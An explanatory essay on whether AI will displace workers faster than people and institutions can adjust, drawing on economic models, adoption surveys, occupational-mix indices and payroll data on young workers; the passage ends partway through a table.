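# Whether AI will displace workers faster than they and their institutions can adjust

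## The worry, and why the speed of job loss could matter

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring about a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They named one risk, large-scale job displacement, and also the prospect of major gains in living standards. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, helped organise the statement. He said in the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, while "AI may give us only a few years".

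Korinek's remark is about how fast jobs will go, whereas arguments about machines and work are usually about how many will go and how many will replace them. The intuition is that a slower loss is easier to absorb. An economy might lose three in ten of its present jobs over forty years without much distress, because most of the people in those jobs would retire and their children would train for something else. The same loss in five years would fall on people in mid-career, and on colleges and benefit offices that governments had sized for far fewer people.

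The signatures don't settle whether the warning is right. The list was nearing 2,000 names two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), largely because the organisers had kept the text brief and unspecific. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *We are driving in the fog* that the text is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed for a reason that has little to do with speed. He thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of AI, one that replaces people instead of helping them.

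### Displacement and adjustment

Displacement means the loss of jobs, or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. The official American count instead covers people aged 20 and over who lost a job they had held for at least three years because the plant closed or moved, work ran short or the employer abolished the position, whatever the underlying reason. It leaves out people who were never hired. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) gives a total of 3.3 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025, about 1.1 million a year, and reports that 66.1% of them were back in work by January 2026. The bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that another 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, some of them presumably because they had retired.

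Displacement is also different from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found, as Lichtenberg reports, that they disagree most about jobs often called at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

Workers and institutions adjust to displacement through new jobs, retraining, moving, retirement, benefits, and changes to schooling and laws. In the past, most of the adjustment came from new jobs. Automation took over old tasks while firms invented new tasks and occupations, which is why *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes past displacement as "largely self-correcting".

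How long the correction takes depends on who can fill the new jobs. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses US census data on men to compare two episodes. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line raised demand for manufacturing occupations, and employment in them grew quickly, with similar growth among older and younger workers. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand for a different set of occupations. Pay in those jobs rose fast for twenty years, but employment picked up only after 2000, and younger workers supplied all of the growth. Their explanation is that workers in 1900 already did tasks fairly similar to the new factory work, whereas the typical worker in 1980 did tasks very different from computer-intensive work. On this account, when the skills differ that much, adjustment is only as fast as the replacement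 of older generations by younger ones. The study covers occupations that gained from a technology, so it provides evidence on how fast new jobs fill, but only indirect evidence on what happened to people who lost old ones.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Korinek set out the longer argument behind his remark in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). To keep the analysis clear, he explicitly assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within the foreseeable future, and that robots will soon afterwards be able to do any physical task. By AGI he means AI that can do any intellectual task at or above the human level. He also takes other futures seriously. His slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), list business as usual first among the scenarios to which he gave more than a 10% chance.

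Most of the 2024 paper is about where the economy ends up, and that argument does not depend on how fast it gets there. In an industrial economy, output depends on capital and labour, and labour is the scarce ingredient, so wages rise as technology improves. With AGI, machines do the same work as people and add to the supply of labour. Firms can build more machines, so labour is no longer scarce and wages fall even as output soars. Korinek's remedy is to give a small share of the extra output to the workers who lose.

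Korinek raises the problem of speed in one sentence under the third of his eight policy challenges, social and political stability. He writes that rapid change could outrun the ability of social and political institutions to adapt, and so erode public trust in democracy. He makes a similar remark about international bodies under the eighth challenge. He offers no separate evidence for the claim, but two other parts of the paper, on skills and on benefits, make it more concrete. He argues that AGI would make much of what people learn at university obsolete, and he sees the beginning of this in experiments where less experienced workers gained more from AI tools than experts did. Retraining would help little if the new skills soon became obsolete too. Many benefits also depend on employment. People earn pensions through decades of work and draw unemployment pay when they lose a job, and in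 many countries they get health cover through work. A society with far less paid work would need benefits that do not depend on it, and would have to legislate for them while its labour market was in turmoil.

To describe how wages might change along the way, Korinek draws on a model he built with Donghyun Suh. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As technology advances, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking, though people can still do them too. This raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines and buildings then makes those remaining tasks more valuable, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

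Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

- **Business as usual.** The stock of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year and never runs out. Output grows about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages grow a little at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output ends up growing 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years.** The collapse in wages comes in about year 3.
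- **A burst of automation.** Machines take over a large block of tasks quickly, perhaps most desk work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover from around year 9, once investment has caught up.

The burst bears most directly on speed because people keep a role in the long run but still suffer years of very low pay. Faster automation can also help workers, however. Where a long tail of human tasks remains, the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose for their model imply that it raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Above that rate wage growth slows, and above about 18% a year wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the work, with no later recovery. Slowing automation can therefore protect wages, but in the 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would start doing so around year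 14 and would eventually give up almost all of the output the economy could have produced.

The model has no unemployment, because workers move to another task at once, at whatever wage it pays. Korinek and Suh list the costs of such moves among the things still to add. Fast automation hurts workers in the model because investment lags behind it. The model does not include the time people need to retrain.

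A standard objection to this worry rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does what it is relatively best at, even if one of them is better at everything. On this view, people would always have something to sell to an economy full of machines. Korinek accepts the principle but denies that it protects wages. It implies that trade benefits both sides, he argues, but doesn't predict how those benefits change over time. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some things, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. His argument shows that wages could fall a long way, but not that they will. It also means that AI could do great damage to workers without much unemployment, if people stay in work at much lower pay.

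Korinek himself gives several reasons why the change could be slower than in the 5-year scenario. Even after machines become good enough, firms need time to produce and install them. Much of what experienced workers know isn't written down, so machines would have to learn it through practice. Customers may not trust a machine, and the law reserves some roles for people, such as judges and company officers. He expects consultants and car workers to be replaced sooner than government employees, because their employers face more competition. Some demand for people might last longer still, in childcare, sport, religion and the oversight of AI. He expects most of these obstacles to fade with time. But they still matter if the worry is about speed, because each year of delay gives people more time to change pensions, schools and laws.

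### The same automation at two speeds

Korinek's scenarios vary the amount and speed of automation together. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, compares economies that end with the same amount of automation and differ only in how soon they reach it.

Automation in his model follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again towards the end. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual change that has already happened, it grows at a yearly rate of κ × *a* × (1 − *a*). The parameter κ (kappa) determines how fast the change happens, but not how large it eventually is. Each lost job adds one worker to a pool of unemployed people who are retraining. They leave the pool either by finding a different kind of work, at a rate ρ (rho) that represents the country's retraining capacity, or by permanently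 giving up looking for work, at a rate μ (mu).

The yearly flow of displaced workers peaks at the halfway point, where *a* × (1 − *a*) reaches its maximum of one quarter. The peak flow is therefore the total share displaced × κ/4, so doubling the speed, κ, doubles the peak without changing the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of all workers eventually lose their jobs, that ρ is 0.5, so a displaced worker spends an average of two years in the pool, and that nobody gives up.

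| | Slow (κ = 0.2) | Fast (κ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 10% to 90% of the change | about 22 years | about 5.5 years |
| Peak flow of displaced workers | 1.5% of workers a year | 6% of workers a year |
| Ceiling on the resulting unemployment | 3% | 12% |

The ceiling is the peak flow divided by ρ, because a pool that large loses people as fast as they can ever arrive. The actual peaks in this example are about 2.9% and 9%, because the fast wave starts to subside before the pool has filled. In a workforce the size of America's, roughly 170 million, a peak flow of 1.5% is about 2.5 million people a year, and 6% is about 10 million. The official count of 1.1 million a year is a rough comparison, and it is low because it leaves out everyone with less than three years in the job.

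Even so, the fast economy in the table recovers completely. Displaced workers spend two years out of work on average regardless of speed, so total unemployment over the transition is the same, and speed only concentrates it in a shorter period. That concentration can itself do harm, for example to public budgets, but Levy Yeyati goes further and argues that fast adoption makes some of the loss permanent.

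### What the permanent loss depends on

That claim does not follow from the S-curve. If μ is constant, a displaced worker has the same chance of giving up, μ/(ρ + μ), whether the wave is fast or slow. With ρ at 0.5 and μ at 0.05, one displaced worker in eleven gives up, which is 2.7% of all workers in the example at either speed. Levy Yeyati's appendix contains the same formula, and κ can affect the share of displaced workers who give up only by changing μ.

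The argument therefore depends on why people give up. Levy Yeyati assumes that μ rises when new arrivals outnumber the people whom the retraining system is placing in work, and also when pay falls in the jobs they are training for, as retrained workers crowd into a fixed set of tasks. Both assumptions are plausible. He points to research on American regions that faced Chinese import competition, where losses of employment and pay lasted more than a decade and many people left the labour force for good. He chose the response to low pay to be consistent with that research. He leaves the response to congestion for later work to estimate from differences between countries, so the size of that effect is still largely a guess.

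The model may understate the danger of fast job loss because it does not cap how many people can retrain each year. The abstract describes a retraining pipeline with finite capacity, but in the model the number of people who find new work each year is ρ times the size of the pool, so it grows as the pool grows. A real college has a fixed number of places. If a country could retrain at most 2% of its workers a year, the slow wave in the table would never fill the places, while the fast one would need more places than exist. People would then wait longer, and more of them would drop out before retraining, so speed would cause permanent loss even with μ constant.

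In another respect, the model overstates the harm. The minimal version leaves out productivity gains. The full version includes them in its wage equation, but Levy Yeyati then sets them aside on the grounds that they are small early in the transition. Higher output would raise demand for the remaining kinds of work and support wages. He acknowledges that leaving this out exaggerates the fall in wages, the number of people who give up and the case for intervention, though he expects that some case for intervention would remain.

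His main simulation has 35% of workers displaced, with ρ at 0.2, and compares a slow path (speed 0.15) with a fast one (speed 1.00). Labour force participation starts at 100% in the model and settles at 93.2% on the slow path and 85.3% on the fast one. Wages for people in non-routine work are lower on the fast path for about 33 years and higher after that, because so many potential competitors have left the labour force. Average pay would look healthy in the end, but judging the transition by it would overlook the people who had left.

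Levy Yeyati considers speeds of 0.3 to 0.6 realistic, which would mean that the main part of the change takes between about 7 and 15 years. A speed of 1.00 is well above that range. He calculates that the best speed for society is 0.36. The market speed he draws beside it, 0.90, is only an illustration and is also above the range. By his figures, real economies could be adopting AI slightly too slowly or considerably too fast. The range comes from surveys that record whether firms use AI at all. A firm can answer yes without having cut any jobs, so a curve fitted to those answers may rise well before displacement does.

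New work could also ease the problem. In an extension of the model, new tasks appear along their own S-curve. The faster they appear, the less wages fall, the fewer people give up and the weaker the case for slowing AI. There also have to be enough new tasks to employ the people who retrain for them. Even with an unlimited supply, some people in the model would still leave the workforce permanently, because congestion in retraining would discourage them.

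### Retraining and the best speed

In this model, firms adopt AI faster than is best for society because they don't bear the harm from longer retraining queues or from workers giving up. More retraining capacity raises the best adoption speed, because displaced workers can move into new work sooner. Levy Yeyati wants governments to build that capacity before the peak, when it does the most good, and to subsidise firms that retrain their own staff, who then never join the public queue. A follow-up, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), adds age to the model. Older displaced workers give up more readily and complete retraining less often, so an ageing workforce copes worse with fast adoption even where the training system is no weaker.

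*The AI Layoff Trap* models an economy in which displaced workers spend less, reducing every firm's revenue. Each firm still gains by automating, whatever the others do, so firms automate too much even though they all foresee the fall in demand. In the model, retraining reduces this excess but doesn't eliminate it, and a universal basic income supports living standards without changing the incentive to automate.

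## How fast AI is entering work, compared with electricity, computers and the internet

Levy Yeyati took his range for κ, the speed parameter, from surveys that ask whether firms use AI. Similar surveys are also behind the common claim that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) made a version of this claim at the start of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, writing that AI differs from earlier technologies in its "unprecedented adoption speed". The report is the September 2025 edition of a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

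In the United States, 40% of employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have one. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two.

### Where the numbers come from

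Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that the share of workers who used AI in their job "a few times a year or more" rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. The 40% includes both people who used it a few times in the year and people who work with it all day. Only 19% used it a few times a week or more, and 8% used it daily. Among production and front-line workers, frequent use didn't rise (11% in 2023, 9% in 2025).

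For electricity, Appel and colleagues cite a study of how power lines reached rural America. A farm family in 1920 could not sign up for electricity unless a utility had built a line nearby, so the 30-year figure mostly measures construction. The computer figure also covers households, and it measures ownership of an expensive machine. Only the internet comparison, from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), compares people's use of one technology with their use of another.

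| | Who counts as an adopter | When the clock starts | What adopters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at work (Gallup) | Employees who use it a few times a year or more | 2023, Gallup's first measurement | A device they usually had already |
| Electricity | Farm households with a supply | Electrification of the cities | A power line and wiring |
| Personal computer | Homes with a computer | 1981, the IBM PC | A costly machine |
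| Internet (Bick and colleagues) | People who use it anywhere | 1995, when the network opened to commercial traffic | A computer, a modem and a subscription |

Appel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They attribute AI's speed partly to the digital infrastructure already in place after the slower spread of computers and the internet, and partly to people being able to use AI by typing or speaking, without training. These reasons help explain the speed but don't reduce it. The bigger limitation for judging the risk to jobs is that all four comparisons measure use rather than effects on employment. Appel and colleagues list the consequences for local labour markets among the questions they hope other researchers will answer with their data.

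### At work and at home

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their surveys for this kind of comparison. In August and November 2024 they surveyed just over 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online. They asked whether people used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request, for their job. The US government's monthly household survey began asking workers the same question about computers in 1984. The online panel wasn't a random sample, so they weighted the answers to match the population. They also ran the questions through a second survey provider and got nearly the same result. People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, but a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address had found similar use of ChatGPT.

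Two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of adults used generative AI, either at work or outside it. The internet had reached 20% of people after two years and 60% after seven. Bick and colleagues concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the computer. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, compared with 27% who used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, generative AI spread much faster, with 34% using it, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984.

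The obvious reason is price. A family in 1984 had to spend a lot of money to find out whether a home computer was useful, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Home use matters a little for jobs, because people who learn to use AI at home may take it to work. But asking a chatbot for recipes doesn't change anyone's employment, so the comparison at work matters more.

That comparison also depends on the starting dates. Apple, Commodore and Tandy were already selling popular computers in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look slower. The 1984 question also covered any computer, so some of the 25% were probably using terminals connected to much older kinds of machine. Both points make AI adoption look faster by comparison. But companies were selling AI writing and coding tools before ChatGPT, and counting from then would make AI adoption look slower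 too.

The three economists have since revised their estimates, and their earlier finding that AI was only keeping pace with the computer at work is out of date. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, reports that 45% of adults used generative AI in late 2024 and that adoption at work had been faster than the computer's. The working paper covered the same months, so the difference doesn't come from later growth. The current quarterly series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, puts use at work at 33% and 31% in the two quarters for which the working paper had reported 27%. In the last quarter of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 25% for computers three years after the IBM PC's release.

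### The objection about intensity

Bick and colleagues also asked how much of the working day people used AI for. In late 2024, about a third of those who used generative AI for work had used it every workday of the previous week. On the days they used it, 32% spent an hour or more with it and 21% spent less than 15 minutes. Across the whole workforce, this came to between 1% and 5% of all work hours in the working paper, and between 1% and 7% in the journal version.

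Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who argue that AI is a "normal technology", made this their main objection to the headline figures. Using the first round of the survey, they pointed out that 40% of adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also said the comparison with the computer ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer in the 1980s. They thought that, depending on the measure, AI might even be spreading much more slowly than the computer did. The blogger oliviahelens quotes the passage in *AI is Not Normal Technology* before replying to it.

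In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products firms build with it, the first use of those products, and the adaptation that follows. A new model can appear overnight, but a hospital or an insurance company still has to work out where it is safe to use, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to redesign. A better model does not speed up that work. If he is right, the early part of an adoption curve is little help in predicting when the economic effects will arrive.

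The point about price is correct, and Bick and colleagues also say that equal adoption doesn't imply equal benefits when one of the technologies is nearly free. But this is little reassurance about speed, because a cheap technology may well displace people sooner than an expensive one. The point about hours is harder to settle, because the 1984 survey didn't measure how long people spent at their computers. Many early users were secretaries and other office staff, who may have been at the keyboard for most of the day. So the computer could have taken up more of the working day than AI did the same number of years after its introduction, even though fewer people used it.

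Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues the opposite, that people are taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. It starts from a chart of American households, from electricity to the internet, in which newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones. The chart is reasonable evidence that diffusion has sped up over time. It is weaker evidence about how intensively people use a technology, because it records the share of households that use each one and most of its entries are consumer electronics.

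In a footnote crediting Korinek, Appel and colleagues write that skilled workers used to figure out how to put a new technology to work in each firm, and that AI might now do part of that job itself. If so, the lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would shrink as models improve. The evidence for this is thin so far. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use of Claude per person could even out across US states within two to five years, whereas major twentieth-century technologies took about half a century to spread across the country. The estimate rests on a single three-month change in the use of one company's product, and Anthropic says it can't rule out a much slower pace.

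Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not any particular forecast, so rising adoption alone can't refute it. But their numbers are out of date. The survey team's current estimate for the third quarter of 2024 is 4.1% of work hours, already above the top of the range they used.

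### The figures for 2026

*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, gives the same survey's newest estimates of how intensively AI is used. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* has results up to August 2026. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports results from the Census Bureau's survey of firms.

| United States | Earlier | Latest |
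|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 33%, Q3 2024 | 45%, Q2 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week (The FRED Blog) | 28%, Q3 2024 | 39%, Q2 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by it (The FRED Blog) | 4.1%, Q3 2024 | 6.3%, Q2 2026 |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimate (The FRED Blog) | 1.6%, Q3 2024 | 2.2%, Q2 2026 |
| Employees who use AI a few times a year or more (Gallup) | 40%, 2025 | 53%, August 2026 |
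| Employees who use AI daily (Gallup) | 8%, 2025 | 16%, August 2026 |
| Firms that use AI (Allen) | not comparable | 18%, end of 2025 |

Assisted hours grew by roughly 28% a year over this period. At that rate the share would double about every three years and reach only around 13% in 2029. Daily use is growing faster: it doubled in little more than a year.

The figure for firms is hard to compare with earlier ones because the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025. Under the old method, adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September. The figure for firms is much lower than the figure for workers, probably because employees often start using AI on their own before their employer has decided whether to use it, and because a count of firms gives a small restaurant the same weight as a bank.

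Even where AI use is common, it usually covers only part of the job. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey team, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But AI use reaches half of the people who do a task in fewer than 3% of tasks. The team calls adoption widespread but shallow. Similarly, Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14% of employees in organisations that had brought in AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

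These surveys may miss some of the work that AI does, however, because they record how long people say they spent using it. An AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, can work for hours after a single instruction, and the person who gave the instruction might report five minutes of use.

### How much of the work people hand over

Anthropic's records give some idea of how much people delegate to Claude. The Economic Index sorts conversations into automation, where Claude does the task with little input, and augmentation, where the user learns something, asks for feedback or works on the task with Claude. Between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, the share of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39%. Among business customers who connect their own software to Claude, Appel and colleagues classed 77%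 of use as automation, partly because there is often no person present to converse with Claude.

They gave two explanations for the rise on Claude.ai, with different consequences for workers. If the rise came from better models that could do more tasks, the people who do those tasks for a living would be at greater risk. If it came from users learning how to delegate, the workers who learned fastest might be paid more.

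In November 2025, whole-task delegation was back down to 32%, and augmentation made up 52% of conversations. Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated how quickly automation was growing, though it still saw an upward trend over the year. Augmentation was at 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land's report on the March edition.

This offers little reassurance, because a growing part of the work no longer happens in chat. Anthropic (2026) notes in the June edition that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks done by agents. The median chat that ends in a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session with the same result in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contains one human prompt. Some of the people who used to delegate in chat may have moved to agents. Chat records are also hard to sort by task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues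 (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that attempts to do so tend to put too many chats into generic activities that belong to many occupations.

Anthropic is an extreme case of intensive AI use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few employers resemble an AI company, and most have further to go before they could use AI this way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which gathered interviews from 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Such reorganisation is the slow stage in Narayanan and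 Kapoor's account.

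## Whether jobs are changing faster than in earlier transitions

Adoption surveys record how many people use AI and for how long. To see whether jobs are changing, economists compare the number of people in each occupation over time.

Researchers often summarize counts of workers by occupation in a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation, has moved between two dates. The index is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. In an economy with only clerks, nurses and builders, for example, their shares might move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 45%, 32% and 23%. The changes of 5, 2 and 3 points add up to 10, so the index is 5 points. Halving avoids counting each shift twice, because the nurses and builders gain the share that the clerks lose. An index of 5 points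 means that 5% of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

The index leaves out some important information. If every occupation shrank by a tenth, millions of people would be out of work, but the index would still be zero because each occupation's share of employment would be unchanged. It also doesn't distinguish between a bank that dismisses its clerks and one that lets them retire without replacing them. And if AI takes over half of a job's tasks but the job keeps its name, the index counts it as unchanged.

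### The Yale index

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, compared the index since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the index during the arrival of computers and the internet. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, its researchers reasoned that if generative AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk. After 33 months, they found the labour market broadly stable. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which beSpacific reprinted from the Lab's October 2025 findings, reports that the job mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was common at work. Occupations with high AI exposure showed no distinctive change in employment or unemployment.

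According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised the report, the mix of jobs shifted by about 7 percentage points in the six years after 1996, as the internet spread, and the change since ChatGPT was running about one point higher. In a workforce the size of America's, one point is roughly 1.7 million people, which is a lot of people but a small departure from the earlier path.

In June, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the Yale researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and thought its impact resembled that of the early internet. *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* (Particle.news) reported that their data through March showed no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors. That result rules out a collapse, but there could still be a decline too small for the survey to detect.

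### How calm the internet years were

The internet years were not very disruptive by historical standards, which affects how reassuring the comparison with them is. David Deming, one of the economists behind the adoption survey, and two colleagues traced the American job mix back to 1880 in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). They found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had already reported in *False Alarmism* (2017) that Americans' movement between occupations was at a historic low, and concluded that people should stop worrying.

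The job mix is changing about as fast as it did around 2000, which is slow by the standards of the past 140 years. This is good news for now, but it also means that most people in mid-career have never worked through a fast transition, and the colleges and benefit offices that serve them have had little recent practice in handling one.

The main shift in the earlier period was out of farming. Deming and colleagues report that 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1880 and that the movement to other work lasted until 1960. Even if farm work had vanished by then, its decline would have moved the Yale index by 41 points in 80 years, or about half a point a year. That rate can't be fairly compared with the internet era's higher one, 7 points in six years, because the farming figure follows a single group of jobs, while the index adds up movements among all occupations, including small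 ones that later reverse and survey errors. Eighty years is also about two working lives, so much of the shift could have happened through children taking different work from their parents.

Change has sped up since 2017. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a blog post on the Deming paper, notes that the latest four years in the data looked more disruptive than any since the 1970s, but that it was too early to separate the effects of AI from those of COVID-19. Some of the causes had nothing to do with chatbots. There were 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, as customers moved to online shopping. A later version of the paper, *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025), puts the fall in retail sales jobs at 25% in a decade and finds that science and technology jobs had increased their share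 of employment by more than half since 2010. Like the Yale researchers, the three economists found an acceleration that was under way before AI could have caused much of it.

### The telephone operators

National averages are also a poor measure of what happens to the people whose own jobs disappear. In the early 1900s, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network, and most of the operators' jobs were lost. Cities made the change at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses those differences to estimate how automation affected the women who lived there.

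Young women who came of working age after the change were no less likely to have a job. Growth in clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, made up for the lost switchboard jobs. Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through linked census records and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

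Nationally, the automation of telephone switching was slow. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and then spent decades on the change. The whole process took nearly a century from the invention, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). The slow pace gave later generations time to find other work, and the labour market as a whole adjusted well. But it was little help to operators whose own exchanges were about to be automated, and many of the women who were displaced did not adjust well.

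The evidence so far suggests that most people already in jobs exposed to AI have kept them, while newcomers have found fewer openings.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It matches job titles to occupations and sorts the occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Payroll records don't rely on people describing their own jobs, and the sample is large enough to separate workers by both age and occupation.

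Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed group, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they find no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

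The 19% figure measures the gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so successful adjustment can make it bigger. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten who would have become analysts become nurses instead, the groups end up at 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18%, with nobody out of work. Something like this may have happened in the data, where growth in less exposed jobs made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%. But young people did fall behind, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

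A change of this size would hardly show in the Yale index. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11% fall among those in the exposed groups would remove at most about 0.6% of all workers. If older people in the same occupations gained jobs, their gains could offset even that loss in the occupation's share of workers. One group's prospects can therefore change quickly while the total holds steady, so the stability that the Yale researchers found is compatible with the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. A gap in one group also doesn't show that the whole market is failing to adjust.

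### Hiring that never happens

Employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or because fewer people join. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed for workers of all ages. The employment gap between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures among young workers slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so a rise in dismissals can't explain the gap.

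Hiring fewer people spares those already in work, but official figures on layoffs and displaced workers don't count the people who were never hired. A graduate who is turned down may be counted as unemployed, but not if she takes a job in a shop or goes back to college.

If employers cut jobs only by hiring less, employment can shrink no faster than workers leave. In an occupation where a tenth of workers leave each year, it can fall by at most a tenth a year. Faster cuts would require layoffs, so rising layoffs in exposed jobs would be a sign that displacement had outrun normal turnover. There are a few hints of this already. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, and Particle.news reports that US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and gave AI as a reason for nearly half of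 them. But some analysts think companies use AI as a catch-all excuse, and the payroll data through June show no general rise in departures.

### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where Claude mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with the most automation, but it didn't fall in the same way where Claude mostly helped, and workers over 40 did slightly better in those jobs. The researchers suggest this is because AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings, more easily than knowledge from years of practice.

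But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. They tend to be better-paid office jobs, and more of their workers have degrees. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes studies comparing exposed and unexposed occupations as inconclusive for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect either. They tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. The table gives the resulting estimates of the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

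| Adjustment | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
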